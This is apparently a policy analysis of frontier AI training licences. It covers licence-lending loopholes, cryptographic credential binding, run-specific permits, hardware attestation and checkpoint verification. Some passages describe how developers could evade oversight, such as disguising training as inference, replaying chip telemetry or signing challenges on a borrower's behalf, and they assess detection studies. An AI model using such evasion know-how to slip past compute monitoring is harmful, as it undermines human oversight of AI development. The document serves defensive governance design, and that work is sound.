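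| Question | Clear case | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the design and the data? | Birch | Alder chose the design; Birch supplied much of the data |
| Who can stop the run? | Birch, at a week's notice | Alder at any time; Birch by withholding money at two agreed stages |
| Who pays? | Birch, $880 million | Birch, $500 million; Alder, $320 million |
| Who bears the loss? | Birch | Each loses what it put in |
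| Who receives the weights? | Birch | Both |

In the clear case, the training run is Birch's, even though Alder's engineers type every command. If only Alder has a licence, the authority has examined Alder, which will no longer have the model by the end of the year, but not Birch, which will have it.

In the mixed case, Alder has the stronger claim to be in charge, but the authority should assess both Alder and Birch rather than choose between them. Alder is training a model for itself, and Birch is getting a frontier model too, so both are real users.

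Birch could make the clear case look like Alder's own project by copying the way DISH structured its partnerships. Birch would lend Alder the $820 million, and the contract would describe Alder as the model's owner. When training finished, Alder would have 30 days to sell the model to Birch for $880 million, which would cancel the debt and leave Alder with $60 million. If Alder didn't sell, it would have to repay the loan at once, and it could not sell the model to anyone else without Birch's consent.

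Under the training contract, Alder would then pay for the run, bear the risk and receive the weights, but in practice it would have to sell to Birch unless it had $820 million to spare. An authority that read only that contract would miss this, so Alder should have to hand over every agreement it has with Birch and sign a statement that there are no others.

### Whose licence should count

Suppose the law requires only the contractor to hold a licence. Cedar would just have to check the company that opened the account, and the authority would have examined the engineers who do the work. Honest contractors would like this rule, since they could take on new clients without waiting for anyone's approval.

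But the rule would also legalise most licence lending. Birch could sign a service contract with Alder, have Alder's engineers run the job, and then take the weights. A company that the authority had refused a licence could do the same. Alder might eventually earn more from training other companies' models than from its own.

If the client's licence is enough, the authority examines the company that will have the model, which is closer to the EU's approach. Small firms with good engineers could work for licensed clients without getting licences themselves, which is a real benefit in a business with so few developers.

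However, if Alder hired an unlicensed contractor, Hazel Systems, nobody would have examined the people running the job. Hazel's staff might secure the weights badly or keep a copy. Platinum's crew showed what can happen when a licence holder does not check the training of the people doing the work.

Birch could also exploit this rule by swapping roles with Alder. Alder would pretend to be the client and hire Birch as its contractor for a token fee. Birch's engineers would then train Birch's model under Alder's licence and keep what the contract called a backup copy. Cedar would see a licensed client and an ordinary subcontractor.

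Requiring both companies to have a licence would deal with both loopholes, because neither could rely on an examination that only the other had passed. The FAA's rule on wet leases is a precedent, since it requires authorisation for both the charter company and the owner who supplies the plane and pilot. Two licensed companies could still lie about a third, for example if the client planned to pass the model to somebody else.

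This rule would impose a heavier burden. A contractor might have to apply for a training licence even if it had no plans for a model of its own. A client that hired Alder because it had no engineers might fail an examination written for developers. Either company's application could delay the other company, and they might already be paying for chips.

An authority could keep the protection and reduce the burden by giving the two companies different kinds of approval. Birch's licence would cover the model's purpose and owners, Birch's plans for using it safely, and everyone who will receive the weights. Alder's would cover its competence as a contractor, including its engineers, security and ability to stop a run. Alder could use the same approval for several clients over a few years, and send the authority a short notice before each job.

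Only Birch's licence would include a computation allowance, so the two companies could not combine allowances. In the mixed case, where both companies keep the model, they would apply together and get one allowance for the run.

### Smaller subcontractors

A subcontractor should need approval only if it can start, change or restart the main training job, or copy the complete weights. Most subcontractors would therefore not need it. A company that labels pictures or cleans text, for example, cannot start the training run and never receives the complete weights. Requiring such companies to apply would give the authority hundreds more files to review and little information about who was in charge.

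Alder should name such firms before they begin work and remain responsible for what they do, as an American charter company is for its agents. Alder could hire Hazel to run part of the job, but Hazel should not be able to pass that part on to another company. At least one Alder employee with the power to stop the run should be on duty whenever Hazel's staff are working on it.

This would still allow freelancers. The FAA lets charter companies use agents as well as employees as crew, provided the company is accountable for them. Alder could likewise bring in experienced engineers for three months, as long as they took instructions from Alder and understood that Birch could not overrule Alder on safety.

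Some contracts will still be hard to classify, so a developer should be able to send the authority a draft and get a written decision within, say, 30 days. If the draft gave Birch too much control for the approvals that it and Alder had, they could change the terms or apply for different approvals before renting any chips. The appeals court had to order the FCC to give SNR and Northstar such an opportunity after the auction, when they had already committed to bids of $13.3 billion.

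Cedar should not have to apply any of these tests, because it can't see most of the contracts. The authority would record in its register that Alder may train one specified model for Birch, and Cedar would refuse a booking that named a different client or contractor.

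## Tying the licence to keys, accounts and named people

Cedar can refuse a booking that isn't in the licence holder's name, but anyone can enter that name. Suppose Alder's licence is a computer file carrying the authority's digital signature, and Cedar accepts the file from whoever sends it. The signature prevents forgery, but a former employee, a hacker or one of Alder's suppliers could still send Cedar an exact copy and ask for 190,000 chips.

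A *bearer* credential, such as a banknote or an ordinary cinema ticket, works for anyone who has it. The internet industry has developed several ways to make a credential usable by only one party, and a licensing authority could borrow them. None has a track record in frontier training, so we have to infer their effect on Alder and Birch from how they work elsewhere.

### Proving possession of a key

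Key binding ties a credential to a cryptographic key, so whoever presents the credential must prove they hold that key. Alder's software creates two matching keys, which are very long numbers. Alder keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it. Anyone may have the public key, which can check a signature but can't make one. The authority writes Alder's public key into the licence before signing it.

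When Alder wants chips, it and Cedar go through a short exchange:

1. Alder sends Cedar the licence and asks for chips on its account, number 2207.
2. Cedar checks the authority's signature on the licence and reads Alder's public key from it.
3. Cedar sends back a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. Alder signs a message containing the nonce, Cedar's name, the account number, the time and a hash of the licence. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if the file does.
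5. Cedar checks Alder's signature against the public key in the licence, and checks that every item in the message is correct.
6. Cedar accepts the licence and never accepts that nonce again.

A thief with a copy of the licence fails at step 4, because the private key isn't in the file. The items in the message prevent more sophisticated attacks. Without the nonce, someone who had recorded one of Alder's signed messages could send it again a month later. Without Cedar's name, a dishonest data centre where Alder also rents chips could forward Cedar's nonce to Alder, collect the signature and present it to Cedar as its own.

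The account number protects Alder from a similar trick. Suppose Birch opens its own account at Cedar, number 3310, and persuades a careless Alder employee to sign the nonce. If the message contains 3310, Alder's software can detect that the account isn't Alder's. If it contains Alder's number, 2207, Cedar will refuse it because the request came from 3310.

### Standards that already do this

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) describes a credential format that would suit a licence well. The format, known as SD-JWT, is an internet standard (RFC 9901). The issuer puts the holder's public key in the credential. To present it, the holder signs a nonce, the name of the intended recipient, the time and a hash of the credential. A licence scheme would add the account number to the signed items. The standard allows extra items but discourages them unless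 there is a compelling reason, and stopping Birch's trick seems compelling enough.

The format also lets a holder hide some of a credential's contents. Suppose the authority wants the licence to include the names of Alder's investors for officials to read, but Cedar doesn't need to know them. The authority replaces each name with a hash of the name combined with a random number. When an official asks, Alder sends the name and the random number, and the official recalculates the hash to check that it matches. Without the random number, Cedar could hash the names of likely investors until one matched. The licence's expiry date and computation allowance should always be visible, since Alder might have reasons to hide them.

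Key binding is optional in this standard, and the party checking the credential decides whether to require it. A licensing law should not leave that decision to the operator, because a sales manager with a large booking at stake might accept a copy of the credential.

The exchange also covers only the moment of booking, while the run lasts three months. After a login, cloud systems usually give the customer's software an *access token*, a code that it attaches to each later request. Ordinary access tokens are bearer credentials, so anyone who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, RFC 8705) describes how to tie the token to a certificate, a file that contains a public key and identifies its owner. The token includes a hash of the certificate. Whenever the customer's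 software opens an encrypted connection, it must prove that it has the matching private key. The server must reject the request if the certificate doesn't match the hash in the token.

Some software, such as an application running in a web browser, can't easily use certificates in this way. For such cases, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449; Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) has the software sign each request separately. The signature covers the type of request, its web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. It doesn't cover the rest of the request, though the standard can be extended to cover more. If Alder's software asked Cedar to start a job, a basic DPoP signature would show that someone with Alder's key had sent a request, but not which job it described.

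Servers using DPoP can require a nonce too. Without one, a hacker who briefly controlled Alder's browser could sign requests with future dates and use them later. The nonce would also inconvenience a lender. Alder couldn't sign approvals in January for Birch to use until March, because Cedar would not have chosen the nonces yet. Alder's key would have to stay online and in use for as long as the loan lasted.

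These standards were built to stop thieves, and they do that well. Fett and colleagues state that a DPoP signature shows possession of a key but isn't enough by itself to decide who gets access. They also acknowledge that malicious software that can use the key will produce valid signatures. Storing the private key in a chip that never releases it stops a thief from taking it, but the chip will sign for anyone who can give it instructions. The SD-JWT standard defines the holder as an entity that received the credential and controls it, but under a training licence, controlling the keys would not make anyone the holder.

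### Two companies called Stripe

Before the authority writes a public key into Alder's licence, it has to know that the key came from the licensed company, not another company with the same name. In 2017, the researcher Ian Carroll showed that a company name can be poor evidence of this.

Web browsers had a special display for *extended validation* certificates. To get one, a website's owner had to show a certificate authority (a company that vouches for websites) that it was a legally registered business. Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as the well-known payments company, which is registered in Delaware. He then obtained an extended validation certificate from Comodo, a large certificate authority. Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes his estimate that the process took him less than an hour and cost about $177. Willison's *12th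 December 2017* breaks this down into $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and reports that Apple's Safari browser displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's address.

Helme, in *The power to revoke lies with the CA*, calls Carroll's certificate "absolutely valid and properly issued" and notes that registered company names need not be unique worldwide. Comodo eventually revoked it, although by then the site contained only Carroll's essay about the problem. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) explains that industry rules prohibit misleading certificates and that Carroll had chosen the name for its potential to confuse.

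In April 2018, after Comodo had revoked the first certificate, Hardeman (2018) complained on a Mozilla discussion list that another certificate authority had issued one to the same Kentucky company. A participant replied that the new certificate fully complied with the rules. Carroll added that Comodo had taken at least four months to revoke the first one. If an operator took as long to notice the wrong Alder, a 90-day training run would already have finished.

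CyberScoop quotes Carroll's conclusion that any method that "ends up giving users a legal entity is fatally flawed". This seems right for people glancing at a browser, who don't know where Stripe is registered. But it is too pessimistic for Cedar, which has only a few customers of this size and can compare their registration numbers. Cedar and the authority just need to use an identifier that no two companies share.

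### A unique number for each company

A company number is unique only within one register, and Kentucky and Delaware keep separate registers. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code intended to be unique worldwide. Each code links to a public record with the company's official name, address and registration details. The two Stripes would have different codes. Regulators promoted the system after the 2008 financial crisis, when it was hard to work out which companies owed each other money.

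The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) counts more than 3.1 million active codes at the end of June 2026, about 92,000 issued in the previous three months. A company is supposed to renew its record every year, but the overall renewal rate is about 57%. A lapsed code still identifies the right company, though the address and other details may be wrong. Cedar should therefore require licence holders to keep their records current, which is a trivial expense for anyone training a frontier model.

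An LEI is public, so Birch could copy Alder's code onto a form. GLEIF's verifiable LEI, or vLEI, deals with this by putting the code in a cryptographically protected digital credential. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* explains that a company first needs an ordinary LEI, then gets a credential for itself, and then separate credentials for people in official roles. Alder's finance director could sign a booking with a credential showing that she holds that post at the company with Alder's LEI. Cedar would not have to phone Alder or trust an email address to know that she was entitled to sign.

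The vLEI is much newer than the LEI and probably far less common. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* records that six issuers joined that year. FF News' *GLEIF Confirms the Shanghai Electronic Certification Authority* reports the approval of a Chinese issuer, and NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* describes a pilot with the European Banking Authority in 2024 and 2025. More issuers make the credential easier to get, but the number of issuers doesn't show how many companies use it. A training authority wouldn't need the vLEI to be widely used, because it could require the dozen or so companies that applied to get one, or issue them an equivalent credential itself.

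None of these measures identifies the company's owners. A front company can get an LEI and appoint a finance director as easily as it can open a bank account, so the authority would still need its ownership checks to expose one.

### Binding the account, the payer and the officers

Keys and identifiers show that the booking came from Alder AI and not from a thief or a namesake. But someone inside Alder could still misuse them, such as a bribed cluster manager who has access to the keys as part of the job.

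Ride-hailing companies have a similar problem. *Transferable Accounts Putting Passengers at Risk* (Windley, 2022) discusses Bolt drivers whose accounts pass to other people. A password is easy to hand over, and a fixed profile photograph helps only if passengers look at it and don't believe the driver's excuse for not matching it. Windley prefers digital credentials bound to a key because their design prevents transfer. Such a credential would stop a buyer who got only the driver's password, but not one who also got the phone holding the key.

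The licence could list the account numbers on which Alder may use it, with one account for each operator. If Cedar's register entry lists account 2207, a manager can't quietly open a second account for Birch and present the same licence there. Cedar would also have to freeze the account's details during the run, so nobody could change the contact address or add an administrator without a new signature from Alder's officers.

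Cedar could similarly accept payment only from one bank account, which the authority has confirmed is Alder's, and return any transfer from Birch or an unknown company. This would catch a careless licence loan, and if Birch paid Alder first, an inspector could find the payment in Alder's bank records. Without this rule, Birch could pay Cedar directly, and Alder's books might contain no record of it.

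The third step is to tie the licence to named people. Alder could register four officers, and Cedar could require two of them, from different departments, to sign any booking that uses the licence. A bribed cluster manager would then need a second officer, such as the finance director, to sign too. Each engineer should also have an individual login with a separate hardware key. With a shared login such as "alder-admin", Cedar could see that somebody was restarting the job but not who it was, which the authority would want to know.

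If the people who must sign are unavailable, Alder's chips could sit idle. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 190,000 idle chips cost $380,000 an hour, so Alder would need deputies for every officer and a quick way to replace a broken key. The replacement procedure would be an obvious target for an impostor, who could phone the authority at midnight, claim to be Alder's security chief and ask it to register a new key for an urgent restart. The authority should call back on a number it already has, require a second officer's approval and warn everyone on Alder's list before the new key works.

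Naming officers also makes them responsible for what they sign. That might discourage some people from helping to lend a licence, though a company that wants to lend one can usually find somebody willing to sign.

### Giving subcontractors their own logins

Honest companies share passwords too, often because it's the quickest way to let a contractor start work. If Alder hires Hazel Systems to look after the job overnight and gives Hazel's engineers its own login, Cedar's records will show Alder working around the clock. An operator that sees this often will stop treating borrowed logins as suspicious.

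RFC 8693, a 2020 standard for exchanging one access token for another, distinguishes *impersonation* from *delegation*. If Hazel impersonates Alder, Cedar's system can't tell them apart. With delegation, Hazel keeps its own identity and the token records that Hazel is acting for Alder.

Hazel's engineer would log in with Hazel's key and send Cedar's login server a token from Alder and one of her own. Alder's token can include advance permission for Hazel to act on Alder's behalf. The server would return a new token that named both companies and had narrower rights. For example, it might allow the engineer to restart the job and read error messages until eight in the morning, but not to copy the weights. When the contract ended, Alder could cancel Hazel's permission without changing anyone else's access.

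If Hazel passed the work on to another firm, the standard could record both names, one inside the other. However, under the standard the earlier names are for information only and do not affect what the current user may do. If the law forbade Hazel to subcontract its part of the run, Cedar's login server would have to refuse to issue the second token.

Delegation works only for companies that are willing to tell Cedar about their contractors. It still makes detection easier, because an honest developer that can add a contractor in five minutes has little reason to share a login. If Cedar sees someone log in as Alder from Hazel's office, it has good reason to ask why.

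### Why a willing lender gets through

Suppose Alder has agreed to lend its licence to Birch. Alder has a current LEI, an approved account, two officers ready to sign and a private key locked in a chip.

Alder could hand over the account, the hardware keys and the officers' credentials, but Birch could then use them for something else. It is safer for Alder to keep them and sign whatever Birch needs. Birch prepares the job, Cedar sends a nonce, Birch forwards it to Alder, and Alder returns the signature. Every check in the six-step exchange succeeds, because Alder is the company named in the licence and has the key.

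Frequent checks would make little difference. If Cedar sent a new challenge every hour, a small program on one of Alder's computers could answer all 2,160 of them over a 90-day run. Requiring a human officer to answer each one would be more work for Alder, but Birch is paying Alder to do it.

Signing for Birch does leave Alder in control, which Birch may dislike. If they fell out on day 60, Alder could stop answering and Cedar would suspend the job. So Birch might insist on getting the keys, which Alder would want to keep. Companies are used to resolving such conflicts with deposits and contracts, but neither company could ask a court to enforce this contract.

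### Making a loan expose other secrets

Cryptographers have long known about willing lenders from their work on anonymous credentials, which let somebody prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing who they are. If nobody can tell who is presenting a credential, its owner can lend it to a friend.

In *Pseudonym Systems* (1999), Lysyanskaya, Rivest and colleagues proposed a way to discourage users from lending their credentials. Each user has a master secret key that is valuable elsewhere, for example because it can sign legal documents in the user's name. In their system, a user cannot give a friend the means to use a credential without also giving away the master key. They concede that they "cannot prevent" a user from handing the key over, and rely on users not wanting to.

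Two years later, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, in *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation*, offered two versions of the idea. One puts an outside secret at risk, such as the key to a bank account. Many people don't have a suitable outside secret, so the other version, which they call "all-or-nothing" sharing, puts all of the user's credentials in the system at risk.

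In the all-or-nothing version, Alder would have one master secret. Whenever an organisation gives Alder a credential, Alder gives it an encrypted copy of the secrets needed to use that credential. The organisation can't read the copy but can confirm that it contains the right secrets and that Alder's master secret would unlock it. The organisation then publishes the copy. If Alder gives Birch its master secret so that Birch can use the training licence, Birch can look up the published copies and unlock the secrets for all of Alder's other credentials.

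The paper also describes a credential for use only once. When the user presents it, the verifier picks a random number *c* and the user must answer with

*r = c × x + s*

where *x* is the master secret and *s* is another secret belonging to that credential. A single answer doesn't reveal *x*, because *s* hides it. A second use of the same credential brings a new random number and a second answer, and subtracting one answer from the other removes *s*:

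*x = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ (c₁ − c₂)*

For example, if *x* is 7 and *s* is 20, the random numbers 3 and 5 produce the answers 41 and 55. The answers differ by 14 and the random numbers by 2, and 14 ÷ 2 = 7, which is *x*. Real secrets are far larger, but the arithmetic is the same. If Alder used a single-run licence at Cedar and let Birch use it at another data centre, the two operators could together work out Alder's master secret. A shared register would be a simpler way to catch the second use, since Alder has no anonymity to protect.

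In the 2001 design, presenting a credential takes each side about 22 of the slowest calculations, and setting up an account with all-or-nothing sharing takes about 200. A modern computer would do either almost instantly.

### How companies escape the penalty

These schemes rely on the borrower receiving a secret, but Birch can borrow Alder's licence without one. Pomcor's *Credential Sharing* describes an adult who connects an identity card to a web server and lets minors use it to pass as old enough to buy alcohol. The server answers the shop's questions on the minor's behalf. The owner never gives away the card's secret, and can refuse to answer questions that would let a minor use the card for anything else. Alder would be doing the same if it signed Cedar's nonces for Birch.

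Pomcor suggests that shops require the same key for proving age and for paying, so that the adult has to pay for the minor's drink. This may discourage an adult dealing with thousands of strangers, but it would hardly deter Alder, because Birch could send it the $820 million in advance.

Finney (2006), in *Re: Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, agrees that answering on someone's behalf defeats the schemes, and adds that putting a secret at risk deters only people who care about the secret. Someone who got a credential with a stolen identity number won't mind if the number becomes public. Finney thinks the only good solution is blacklisting, where the issuer cancels a credential once somebody catches its owner sharing it. For a training licence, the authority could cancel Alder's key in its register, but it would first need to find out about Birch.

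Companies also have ways to avoid this deterrent that a person may lack. Lysyanskaya and colleagues count a business as a possible user, and recognise that a cheating registration body could let in users "who have nothing to lose in the outside world". A front company starts out with nothing to lose. If Birch created Alder and supplied all its money, Alder's bank key would give Birch nothing it didn't already have.

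An established developer has plenty to lose, but it can decide what its key unlocks. Before lending its licence, Alder could move its cash to a different bank or require three directors to approve payments, so that the key alone gave access to very little. The authority could insist that the key remain valuable and check this every week, but honest developers could then lose their licence, bank account and contracts in a single break-in. Pomcor doubts that many people would risk a bank account for an anonymous credential, and Alder's insurers would probably object even more strongly.

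### Evidence from rented identities

American prosecutions show how North Korean IT workers use hired American identities to take remote jobs with American companies. The workers send the wages home, in breach of sanctions. Someone in the United States usually receives the employer's laptop and connects it to the internet, and the worker controls it from abroad.

In the best-known case, the identities were stolen. Christina Chapman kept dozens of company laptops at her Arizona home as part of a scheme that, according to the Department of Justice, used the identities of 68 Americans, got workers into 309 companies and brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The victims had not agreed to the use of their names, and some ended up with false tax liabilities, so they had a reason to complain.

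Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, an American citizen living in Maryland, used his own identity and genuine documents to get remote programming jobs. He admitted that other people did the work, including a man in Shenyang, China, whom the authorities linked to North Korea. The Department of Justice says at least 13 companies paid him more than $970,000 between 2021 and 2024. One employer put him on a contract for the Federal Aviation Administration, which authorised him to receive a government identity card for access to its buildings and computer systems. Such cards contain cryptographic keys, but these can't stop someone else from using the holder's access if the holder cooperates.

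Three other Americans pleaded guilty in November 2025 to lending their identities to workers abroad. They kept the employers' laptops at home and installed software that let the workers control them. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers. The employers paid about $1.28 million in wages, most of which went abroad. One man, who was in the US Army at the time, received at least $51,000, but the department says the other two received only about $3,500 and $4,500, which suggests that some people will lend their identity for very little money.

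The employers had protections similar to several of Cedar's. They had checked real documents, issued their own laptops, and seen logins from American addresses. Remote control defeated all these checks, because the device and the named person were where they should have been. One of Alder's engineers could likewise log in with a hardware key and let an engineer at Birch take over the screen.

The comparison has limits. These were individuals doing ordinary programming jobs, whereas a frontier training run needs a team, so more people would know about the loan. Alder also has a valuable business to lose. But Birch could pay its accomplices far more than $4,500, and Cedar rarely meets its customer, so it has fewer chances to notice a substitute than an employer that sees its programmer in meetings every week. The prosecutions also cover only schemes that somebody discovered.

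Cedar could check the computers that engineers use to reach the cluster for remote-control software, or supply locked-down laptops itself. That would stop the simplest version, in which Birch's engineers control Alder's computers remotely, but they could still sit beside Alder's engineers and dictate, or send instructions by phone.

The table assumes that Cedar applies each protection properly. "Helps" means that the protection makes the attack harder or leaves evidence.

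| Attack | Key binding | Unique company identifier | Account, payer and officer binding | Visible delegation | Valuable secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger presents a copy of Alder's licence | Stops it | No effect | Helps, because the stranger lacks Alder's account | No effect | No effect |
| A thief replays one of Alder's old signatures | Stops it, if Cedar uses a nonce | No effect | Helps | No effect | No effect |
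| A second company called Alder AI tries to register its own key | No effect | Stops it | Helps | No effect | No effect |
| A bribed manager sells access to Birch | No effect | No effect | Helps, if a second officer must sign | No effect | Little effect, since the secrets belong to the company |
| An honest subcontractor uses Alder's login | No effect | No effect | Helps, if each engineer has a login | Stops the need for it | No effect |
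| Birch sets up Alder as a front | No effect | No effect | Little effect, since Birch chooses the officers | No effect | No effect, since Alder has nothing to lose |
| Alder gives Birch its keys and account | No effect | No effect | Helps, by naming officers who can be held responsible | No effect | Deters it, if the secrets stay valuable |
| Alder keeps its keys and signs for Birch | No effect | No effect | Helps only if Birch pays Cedar directly or an officer refuses | No effect | No effect |
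| Alder's engineers let Birch control their computers | No effect | No effect | Little effect, since the right people have logged in | No effect | No effect |

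## Tying the licence to one training run and its weights

Keys and named officers tie a licence to Alder, but not to a particular training run. The licence permits one run, and Alder can choose which one after the authority issues the licence. Alder could apply with its own project in mind and sell the permission to Birch six months later.

A run-specific permit would take away that freedom. Alder would have to describe the run before the authority approved it, and the permit would then record:

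- the cluster, down to the building and the serial numbers of the chips;
- the dates, say 1 March to 29 May;
- the limit of 5×10^26 FLOP;
- a cryptographic commitment to the code and configuration;
- the storage that will receive the finished weights.

No authority issues permits like this, so their effect on Alder can only be inferred. Researchers have tested several of the checks a permit would need, mostly on small models or single chips.

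The permit would leave Alder with less to lend. Birch couldn't use leftover computation in August or take the permit to another data centre. Birch would also need its code and data ready before Alder applied, so it would have to find a willing holder months earlier. Alder's experiments would need a separate allowance, so that Alder couldn't disguise a loan as an experiment.

### Committing to code without revealing it

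A cryptographic commitment fixes a choice now and lets its maker reveal it later. Alder packages its training code, the model's size and settings, and a list of hashes of its data. It adds a long random number and sends the authority only the hash of the whole package, which hides the contents. Alder can't later find a different package that produces the same hash. To open the commitment, it gives the authority the package and the random number to check against the hash.

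*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes enforcing rules on AI training by having developers commit to their settings and data before a run, when nobody can know exactly what weights will result. This would make it hard to invent a false training history that ends in the right weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer hashes the training data and uses the result to generate the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Changing a single character would change the whole order, so Alder would find it very hard to train on one set of data and later claim that the model came from another.

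### Attesting the machines

On 1 March, Cedar needs to know that the declared code is running on the declared machines. It can establish this through attestation, in which each chip signs a message containing its identity and a hash of the software it has loaded. Cedar then compares both with the permit. The hash must also cover the configuration file, because otherwise a program that reads its settings from a file would pass with any settings.

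Cedar could do this without reading Alder's code. Heim and colleagues explain that many modern chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area where code runs hidden from the machine's owner. With this technique, called *confidential computing*, a customer could prove a chosen fact, such as which data it trained on, and reveal nothing else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends measuring training inside such an environment. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

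Confidential computing would also prevent Cedar from looking at the code or data. If Cedar became suspicious on day 40, it would have to rely on whatever facts Alder had agreed to prove, so the permit should list those facts before the run starts.

Attestation is more reliable against Alder than against Cedar because only Cedar has physical access to the chips. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, though an inspector could probably find the damage afterwards. The authority would therefore need to inspect some of the chips.

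Shavit's calculation suggests that this could be manageable. For an owner of 100,000 chips similar to the H100, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of discovering, within 30 days of its end, a training run that used twice a limit of 1.3×10^26 FLOP. The calculation assumes that every chip's firmware records a hash of the weights in its memory once every ten days on average.

Chips might eventually enforce the permit themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues list hardware caps on FLOP, licences that a chip could check offline, and limits on how many chips can work together. They acknowledge that mechanisms requiring hardware changes may not be ready to deploy.

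### Comparing declared work with observed work

Cedar's billing records show the most computation Alder could have used. At full speed, 190,000 H100s could do about 1.5×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Alder expects to achieve 34% of that speed, which would give 5×10^26 FLOP. If its engineers managed 45%, the run would reach 6.6×10^26 FLOP and exceed the licence's limit, but the bill would be the same. To detect the excess, Cedar would need the chips' own counts of the operations they performed, or a rougher estimate from their power use.

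Network records show which chips work together and how much data enters or leaves the cluster. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to keep the chips steadily busy and exchange little data with anything outside the cluster. A large delivery of data from Birch's office in week five would therefore stand out, though Birch could avoid this by sending everything to Alder before the run.

In 2026, several researchers tested whether measurements like these can distinguish training from *inference*, the use of a finished model to answer questions. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them once a second did not measurably slow the chips. They report that an earlier method using much more detailed counters added 1,200% to 5,300% to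 the running time.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a chip's power cables. They point out that the operator's own software reads the built-in counters, so a dishonest operator could replay old readings. An outside probe would therefore be more useful to an authority that doubts Cedar than to Cedar.

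*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but trained the detector only on recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre.

| Test | What it measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings on nine chip models, with up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases; 3.1% of other work mistaken for training |
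| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one H200 | 97% accuracy | Caught the hardest disguise 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Current in one H200 running a small model | Flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of hidden training; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | 90 seconds of training during the reference recording could completely hide one disguised run |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data centre | Caught at least 96% of undisguised training, with 1% false alarms | The best disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but no more than 13% of day-long runs |

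Disguising training as inference is expensive because it slows the training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that a developer might disguise training by slowing it by 20%. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%, and the two researchers still detected most of the disguised training. Slowdowns in that range would raise the cost of Alder's run from $820 million to between $1.1 billion and $2.7 billion. A determined developer might find cheaper disguises, since Gargiulo and Kulp tried only four.

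False alarms would be a bigger problem at Cedar than in the laboratory. If each of 190,000 chips produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, Cedar would get about 21,600 an hour. It would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips raising them together.

None of these detectors would expose Birch on the licensed cluster, because Alder has declared that it is training a model there. They could catch Birch training on other machines that Alder had booked for inference. Kimpson's method might also be able to learn the declared run's pattern and detect if another run replaced it, but nobody has tested this. It would not help if the declared run had been Birch's from the start.

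### Logging checkpoints and repeating parts of the run

Developers regularly save *checkpoints*, copies of the partly trained weights. Under the permit, Alder would send the authority a hash of each one. The authority could later choose two neighbouring checkpoints, resume training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and check whether this produces the later one. The results won't match exactly because the hardware introduces small differences, so the authority would need to set a tolerance.

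*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientific claims about trained models, chooses the segments with a random number generated only after the developer has committed to its checkpoints. This keeps the developer from preparing only the segments that will be checked. If a tenth of Alder's segments were false, 30 random checks would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. If 1% were false, the checks would miss all of them 74% of the time.

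Repeating one hour of Alder's run would cost about $380,000, the same as leaving its chips idle for an hour. On 1,000 chips it would take eight days, if the model fitted on them. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat the chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints closer together, so the checker has a much shorter piece to repeat. *OVIG* (2026) assigns the repetition to a committee of other machines.

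Choi and colleagues also found a test that needs less computation. A model temporarily performs better on data it has just seen, so each checkpoint should show signs of the data that Alder says came immediately before it. Run on 1% of the data, their tests would take about 1.3% as much computation as the training, which would cost roughly $11 million for Alder's run. Their main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), which is tiny by current standards.

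These tests could expose a switch in the middle of a run. Choi and colleagues took the checkpoints of one training run and replaced everything after the ninth with checkpoints from another. The weights changed abruptly, and the model no longer showed signs of the earlier data. Alder would leave similar traces if it started its own model in March and switched to Birch's in April. The tests can miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, but that would be too little for Birch to train a whole model.

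Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that adds a signed entry to a permanent record after every update of the model and repeats a random sample of updates during training. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by up to 19% and increased memory use by up to 11%. The same slowdown would add about 17 days to Alder's run. The system also works only if the developer cannot alter or imitate the program that signs the record. That is a lot to assume when the program runs on machines the developer controls.

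### Releasing the weights

When training finishes on 29 May, Cedar could encrypt the weights so that only a key in Alder's declared storage can open them, and block every other transfer. The block would have to cover checkpoints too, because one from day 80 is almost the finished model. Alder's engineers could test checkpoints inside the cluster without downloading them.

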